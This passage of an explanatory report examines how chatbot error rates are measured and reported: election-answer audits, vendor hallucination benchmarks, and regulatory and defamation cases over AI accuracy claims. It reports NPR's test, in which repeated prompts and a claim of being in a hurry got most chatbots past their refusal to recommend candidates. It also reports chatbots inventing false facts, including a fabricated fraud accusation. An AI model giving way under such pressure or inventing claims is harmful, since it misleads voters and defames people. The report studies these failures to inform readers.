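A similar argument followed an earlier audit, whose organisers reported in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) that experts had rated half of the AI models' election answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 had invented a service called "Vote by Text" for Californians. Meta replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers, not the public, and the organisers pointed out that public chatbots ran on it. A test through a developer interface is a poor guide to a company's own app, but it may be a fair guide to the many products that other firms build on the same model.

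### From 6% to 90% on election questions

Other groups tested election answers in 2026, and their results appear very inconsistent because they used different definitions. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, graded answers to general English-language questions about voting. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on many news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports the results for the election questions.

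| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| ISD | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Inaccurate or outdated | 13.9% |
| ISD | Inaccurate, outdated, incomplete or unclear | 29% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | Failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

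Two audits that used roughly the same definition got roughly the same result (12% and 13.9%), which is some reason to believe both. They differ again on how many of these answers could mislead voters. ISD treats all of its 12% as potentially misleading, whereas the nonprofit's researchers say this of fewer than half of their wrong or outdated answers. As in the broadcasters' study, Forum AI's combined rate is far above its factual rate. Its factual rate is also much higher than those of the other audits, perhaps because questions about campaigns and issues leave more room for error than questions about polling hours.

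Error rates also depend on the task, since a voter guide has room for many more mistakes than an answer to one question. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates "as high as 48 percent". That figure is the worst result rather than the typical one.

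NPR also ran a small test for McQue's story, separate from the nonprofit's study. Posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter, it asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, including a remark that the user was in a hurry, all but Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That seems right, and the test is better evidence that users can easily get around the refusals than that voters are doing so.

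### Who asks, and who believes the answer

Audits give every question and usually every product the same weight, but people ask some questions and use some products more than others. The marketing firm Evertune estimates in *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, from a large panel of real conversations, that 70% to 85% of people asking chatbots about the parties or the midterms used ChatGPT, and hardly any used Copilot or Perplexity. If that is roughly right, the rate voters encountered in chatbots was probably closer to ChatGPT's one in ten than to the 13.9% average. Evertune sells this kind of analysis, so its numbers deserve some caution, and the chatbot shares don't show how many people simply read Google's summaries.

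It is even harder to tell how often people ask about voting procedures. In August, the same panel recorded about 40,000 prompts a week about the midterms, compared with 650,000 about Republicans or Democrats, but it doesn't show how many concerned deadlines or polling places. Anthropic's figure of 0.01% of US conversations covers requests for a voting recommendation, not questions about where to vote.

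Users also question chatbots differently from auditors. The broadcasters started a new chat for every question, while an ordinary user may have told the chatbot a good deal about themselves. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes research on this variation by Adam Berinsky and colleagues, who say it is too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence a second time usually produces a better answer. A single-question audit doesn't measure this improvement, though it would only help users who think to ask again.

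These audits did not measure how many voters would get a misleading answer or act on it, because the only people who read the answers were looking for errors. A rough estimate can be made from AP-NORC's September survey, in which 12% of US adults had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote. If each of them asked one question and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, about 0.7% of adults would get such an answer. That share would be higher if some people asked more questions, but not everyone who got a misleading answer would act on it, since some would already know the right date, see it on a poster or check with the election office.

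General surveys of trust can't show whether voters would believe a wrong answer, since a person who distrusts AI in general may still believe a registration date that comes with a link. In the experiments, people checked wrong answers about as often as right ones, which suggests that many errors would go unnoticed, but those questions were about trivia, and people may take more care when their vote depends on the answer. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by showing voters in the states concerned the audited answers, right and wrong, letting them look things up, and then asking when they have to register.

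## What companies and testing firms tell consumers about errors

Chatbot companies publish their own error figures, usually when they release a new model. In 2026 OpenAI reported that one model made about half as many false claims as its predecessor, and that a second model scored 4.2% on a hallucination test, down from 12.2% for an earlier model. An outside testing firm measured a hallucination rate of 51% for the second model. None of these figures measures how likely an ordinary answer is to be wrong.

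### Half as many false claims

In May 2026 OpenAI made GPT‑5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. The release page, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), reports that the model made 52.5% fewer "hallucinated claims" than the previous default, GPT‑5.3 Instant, on high-stakes prompts in areas like medicine, law and finance. It also reports 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

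The comparison model is a sensible choice because most users were moving from one default to the other. But OpenAI gives neither the starting rate nor the number of prompts. A reduction of about half could mean a drop from 40 false claims in every 1,000 to 19, or from 4 to about 2. A patient would have much more reason to double-check the new model's answers in the first case.

Shorter answers may account for some of the improvement. OpenAI advertises the new model as more concise, and in one example on the page it used 30.2% fewer words than the old one. The company doesn't say whether the 52.5% reduction is in the number of false claims or in the share of claims that were false. If it is in the number, and answers on these prompts contained 30% fewer claims, the error rate per claim would have fallen by only about 32% (0.475 ÷ 0.70 = 0.68).

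How an error appears also matters, as one of OpenAI's own examples shows. A user asks whether some algebra looks right, and GPT‑5.5 Instant replies "Yes - this is correct", then finds a mistake further down and solves the equation properly. OpenAI presents this as an improvement because the old model never found the right solution, but a student who stopped reading after the first line would still have been misled.

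The claim also soon became outdated. According to Sina's *OpenAI：免费版升级为GPT-5.6 Luna，付费版模型强化* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was moving all users to another default model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

### How one set of results can give 21% or 47%

A company can describe the same improvement in several ways, depending on which older model it compares the new one with and what it counts. AIGazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* reports figures from the system card (a technical document released with a model) for GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. An AI grader with web access checked the answers.

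| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The error rate of GPT-5.2, the newest model, was 47% lower than GPT-5.1's when measured by claims and 21% lower than GPT-5's when measured by responses. GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5, so GPT-5.2 looks better when compared with GPT-5.1.

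The choice of unit changes the reported error rate even more, as it did in the sourcing audits. The 5.8% figure, not the 0.8%, measures how often an answer contains a serious mistake.

### A score that changed twice in a day

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on an "internal hallucination benchmark" as 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) told readers that Astra's "hallucination rate also fell from 12.2% to 4.2%".

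Most readers would take that to mean false statements about the world, but the test may have measured something narrower. OpenAI lists the test under "Alignment" without defining it. Elsewhere on the page, it says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, such as what it can do for the user. That is close to the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2, which is 2.9, so the two statements may well describe the same test. If they do, the 4.2% doesn't measure how often Astra gets a date or a drug dose wrong.

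The test conditions also differed from everyday use. OpenAI says its scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. For an error rate, the maximum presumably means the lowest rate. The company ran the tests in its research environment or through its developer interface, and warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output. It offered Astra to ChatGPT users on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, so people on the free plan didn't get the tested model.

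Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that the rates had changed. Early on the afternoon of the release, Astra's rate was 4.2%. By 5:20 p.m. it was 2%, and Sol's had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. By the following evening, both were back at their original values. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model and the test run.

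That explanation is reasonable for a score near 50%, but a few percentage points make up most of a 4.2% error rate. Astra hallucinated much less than Sol in both versions of the table (66% less in one and 79% less in the other), so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" of this test and omits even the number of questions. With 500 questions, a score of 4.2% would mean 21 hallucinations, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 6%. With 5,000 questions, the range would narrow to about 3.7% to 4.8%. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the late changes but wants companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score. OpenAI keeps a dated list of changes to the system card, including a 22 September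 correction to Astra's health scores.

### Only the errors that users noticed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a test of factual errors. The company took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, removed identifying details, and had newer models answer instead. It counted how often the new responses contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. OpenAI reports that Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than Sol, especially at settings where the models reason little before answering.

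OpenAI warns that error rates in this test are much higher than in normal use because it uses conversations where models tend to go wrong. This selection can also make a new model look better than it is. If two models are each wrong on 5% of all questions, but on different ones, a test built from the first model's mistakes would make the second look far better, although neither is more accurate overall. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the flagged mistakes were Sol's own, so we can't tell how much this affects the comparison with Sol.

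Like a survey, the method misses errors that users don't notice. A model could make far fewer mistakes that people catch, such as a wrong football score, but almost as many that they miss, such as a plausible but wrong description of a tax rule. The tax error is more dangerous because the user is likely to act on it. The same limitation applies to the 37.3% figure for GPT‑5.5 Instant.

### What the Artificial Analysis hallucination rate means

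Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models from many companies, reported the 51% hallucination rate for Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for Sol. It also reported that accuracy had risen by four points. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 4.2%, because the two tests use different questions and Artificial Analysis divides by an unusual total.

The test rewards a model for knowing facts and for admitting when it doesn't know them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Each response counts as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that weren't correct. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses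 wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know.

Suppose a hypothetical model gets 60 of 100 questions right, guesses wrongly on 24 and abstains on 16. Its hallucination rate is 60%, because it guessed on 24 of the 40 questions it didn't get right, but it gave wrong answers to only 24% of all the questions. The table compares it with a more cautious model that gets fewer questions right.

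| Result on 100 questions | Knowledgeable model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong | 24 | 16 |
| Abstained | 16 | 64 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 20% |
| Share of all responses that were wrong | 24% | 16% |
| Share of attempted answers that were wrong | 29% | 44% |

The cautious model has a much lower hallucination rate than the other model, but the answers it does give are wrong more often. A consumer who gets an answer is therefore better off if it came from the other model. The cautious model's advantage is that it declines to answer more often, which leaves people to look elsewhere instead of misinforming them.

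Very small models can score well on this measure by declining to answer almost every question. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, which is far smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 1%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model last spring (57%) but a hallucination rate of 86%. These figures imply that it answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly (86% of the 43% it did not answer correctly).

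### The figures for autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis published the following rates in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* in late October and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* in November.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

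Models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to about 60%, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. But the table doesn't show which model gives the fewest wrong answers overall, because that also depends on how many questions each one answers correctly. With a hallucination rate of 59%, a model that answered 80% of questions correctly would be wrong on about 12% of all questions, and one that answered half correctly would be wrong on about 30%.

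Claude Fable 5.2, for example, currently leads the test with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), so it must have answered about 12% of questions wrongly. That is roughly 57% of the questions it did not get right, which is its hallucination rate. If a newspaper printed only that rate, the most accurate model on the list would look like one of the worst.

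The results depend on the model's settings, as OpenAI's own score did. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate as 4% with medium effort and 11% with high effort, so Gemini has no single hallucination rate. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. This should affect the hallucination rate less, because its calculation excludes questions that a model answers correctly.

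The firm keeps some questions private. If models had learned the answers to the public questions in training, they should score higher on those, but the average difference in net score across 86 models was only 0.2 points. The test is therefore harder to game than a company's own. However, it measures recall of difficult facts, while ChatGPT can search the web without being told to before it answers.

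Anthropic has published results that count wrong answers separately from admissions of uncertainty. hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports, from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that the model was wrong on 12.1% of questions in a multilingual test and "unsure" on 55.2%. The questions were hard by design because they came from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Artificial Analysis' formula, which divides wrong answers by wrong and unsure answers combined, would give a hallucination rate of about 18% (12.1 ÷ 67.3). With both shares, readers can see that the model avoided errors mainly by declining to answer, and that it was right only about a third of the time.

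### An error rate of less than one in 100,000

Regulators have intervened when they thought a company's accuracy figure was unsupported. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, it also claimed a "critical" hallucination rate of less than 0.001%, which is the same number.

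To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe hallucination, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. It would also have to define "severe", because a narrow enough definition can make almost any product look safe.

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton said an investigation had found the figures "likely inaccurate" and that they may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. In a 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed to properly disclose how accurate its products are and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* notes that Pieces paid no money but accepted stricter rules for its marketing.

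Pieces disputes this account, saying that Paxton's press release "dangerously misrepresents" the agreement (*Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*, Becker's Hospital Review). The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the advertised rate was false.

### A detector that was right 53% of the time

Workado sold a tool that was supposed to tell human writing from AI writing. The company claimed the tool was over 98% accurate across all types of text from programs like ChatGPT and Claude (Federal Register, 2025). In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the model behind the tool correctly identified AI-generated text only 53.2% of the time, according to Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*.

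The gap probably arose because Workado sold the tool for kinds of text it hadn't tested. According to the FTC's complaint, somebody else had built the model using abstracts of scholarly articles, and Workado never checked whether it worked as well on marketing copy and other everyday writing. A client who trusted the 98% figure could easily have accused an honest freelance writer of using ChatGPT.

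The FTC approved its final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order prohibits the company from making misleading claims about how well its detectors work. The FTC says Workado must have "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes a claim, keep that evidence, and email eligible customers about the settlement.

The order binds only Workado and concerns a detector, not a chatbot. But claims about chatbots can have the same weakness, because a result from one kind of prompt may not hold for others. Under a similar order, a company that published a 2% hallucination score for less than a day would also have had to keep evidence for it.

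### Italy and the missing warnings

In June 2025 the Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on “Hallucinations”* reports the allegation that DeepSeek didn't warn users clearly enough about false or invented answers, which could be an unfair commercial practice. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek accepted binding commitments, as Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) reported on 5 January.

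The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced on 30 April that it had also accepted commitments in two newer cases, from the French company Mistral and the Turkish operator of NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. It made no finding that these companies or DeepSeek had broken the law. Users now see a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window, and clearer information before they register or pay. The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that the companies had 120 days to comply or risk fines.

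DeepSeek's commitments went further. According to GALA's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the company agreed to translate its terms and conditions, which had been available only in English. It also promised to invest in technology that reduces hallucinations, though the authority accepted that current technology can't prevent them entirely.

That promise could do more for users than the warning, because general notices have shown little sign of making people better at spotting errors. A translated warning at least gives Italian users information they may not have had. It serves a different purpose from the notice that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires, because a newcomer can know that a chatbot is an AI without knowing that it invents things.

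### A warning as a legal defence

A notice like the one Italy required of DeepSeek helped OpenAI win a lawsuit in the United States. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who wrote for the website AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. ChatGPT falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights campaigner, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first of its kind.

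Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, without a trial. A statement generally counts as defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as fact. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that the court asked what "a reasonable reader" in Riehl's position would have concluded. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), it counted in OpenAI's favour that users had been warned that ChatGPT sometimes gives inaccurate information, and that Riehl admitted he hadn't believed the accusation.

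The case therefore doesn't settle whether a warning would be enough if the reader had believed the answer. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Goldman thinks little can be learned from the case because Walters' claim was so weak, but also points out that if such warnings are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits of this kind have no future.

In a brief that Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes, Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who passes on a damaging rumour after admitting that it may not be true. The gossip would normally still be responsible, and Walters saw no reason why a company should escape responsibility with "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers".

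A broader objection is that a notice moves the burden of catching errors from the company to the user. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI's terms of use also make users "responsible" for what ChatGPT produces, and in the lawsuit the company described the product as "a private drafting tool". Relying on users to catch errors works only if they check the answers that need checking, but Yazan and colleagues' experiment found no detectable increase in checking when answers were wrong.

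OpenAI's position has some merit. If no developer can prevent every error, a rule that ignored warnings could make a company liable for mistakes it had openly told people to expect. Users are also sometimes the best people to check the output, as when a journalist asks about a document they can read themselves.

Patients who ask about a symptom are less able to anticipate mistakes than the company, which has tested its model and may know which subjects and settings produce the most errors. A general notice gives patients none of that information. Specific notices like those Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested would make the burden on patients fairer.

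Even a perfect notice to users wouldn't protect someone in Walters' position. Riehl received the warning, but the accusation was about Walters, who had no part in the conversation. If a more trusting journalist had published the summary, readers would have seen the accusation without the warning.
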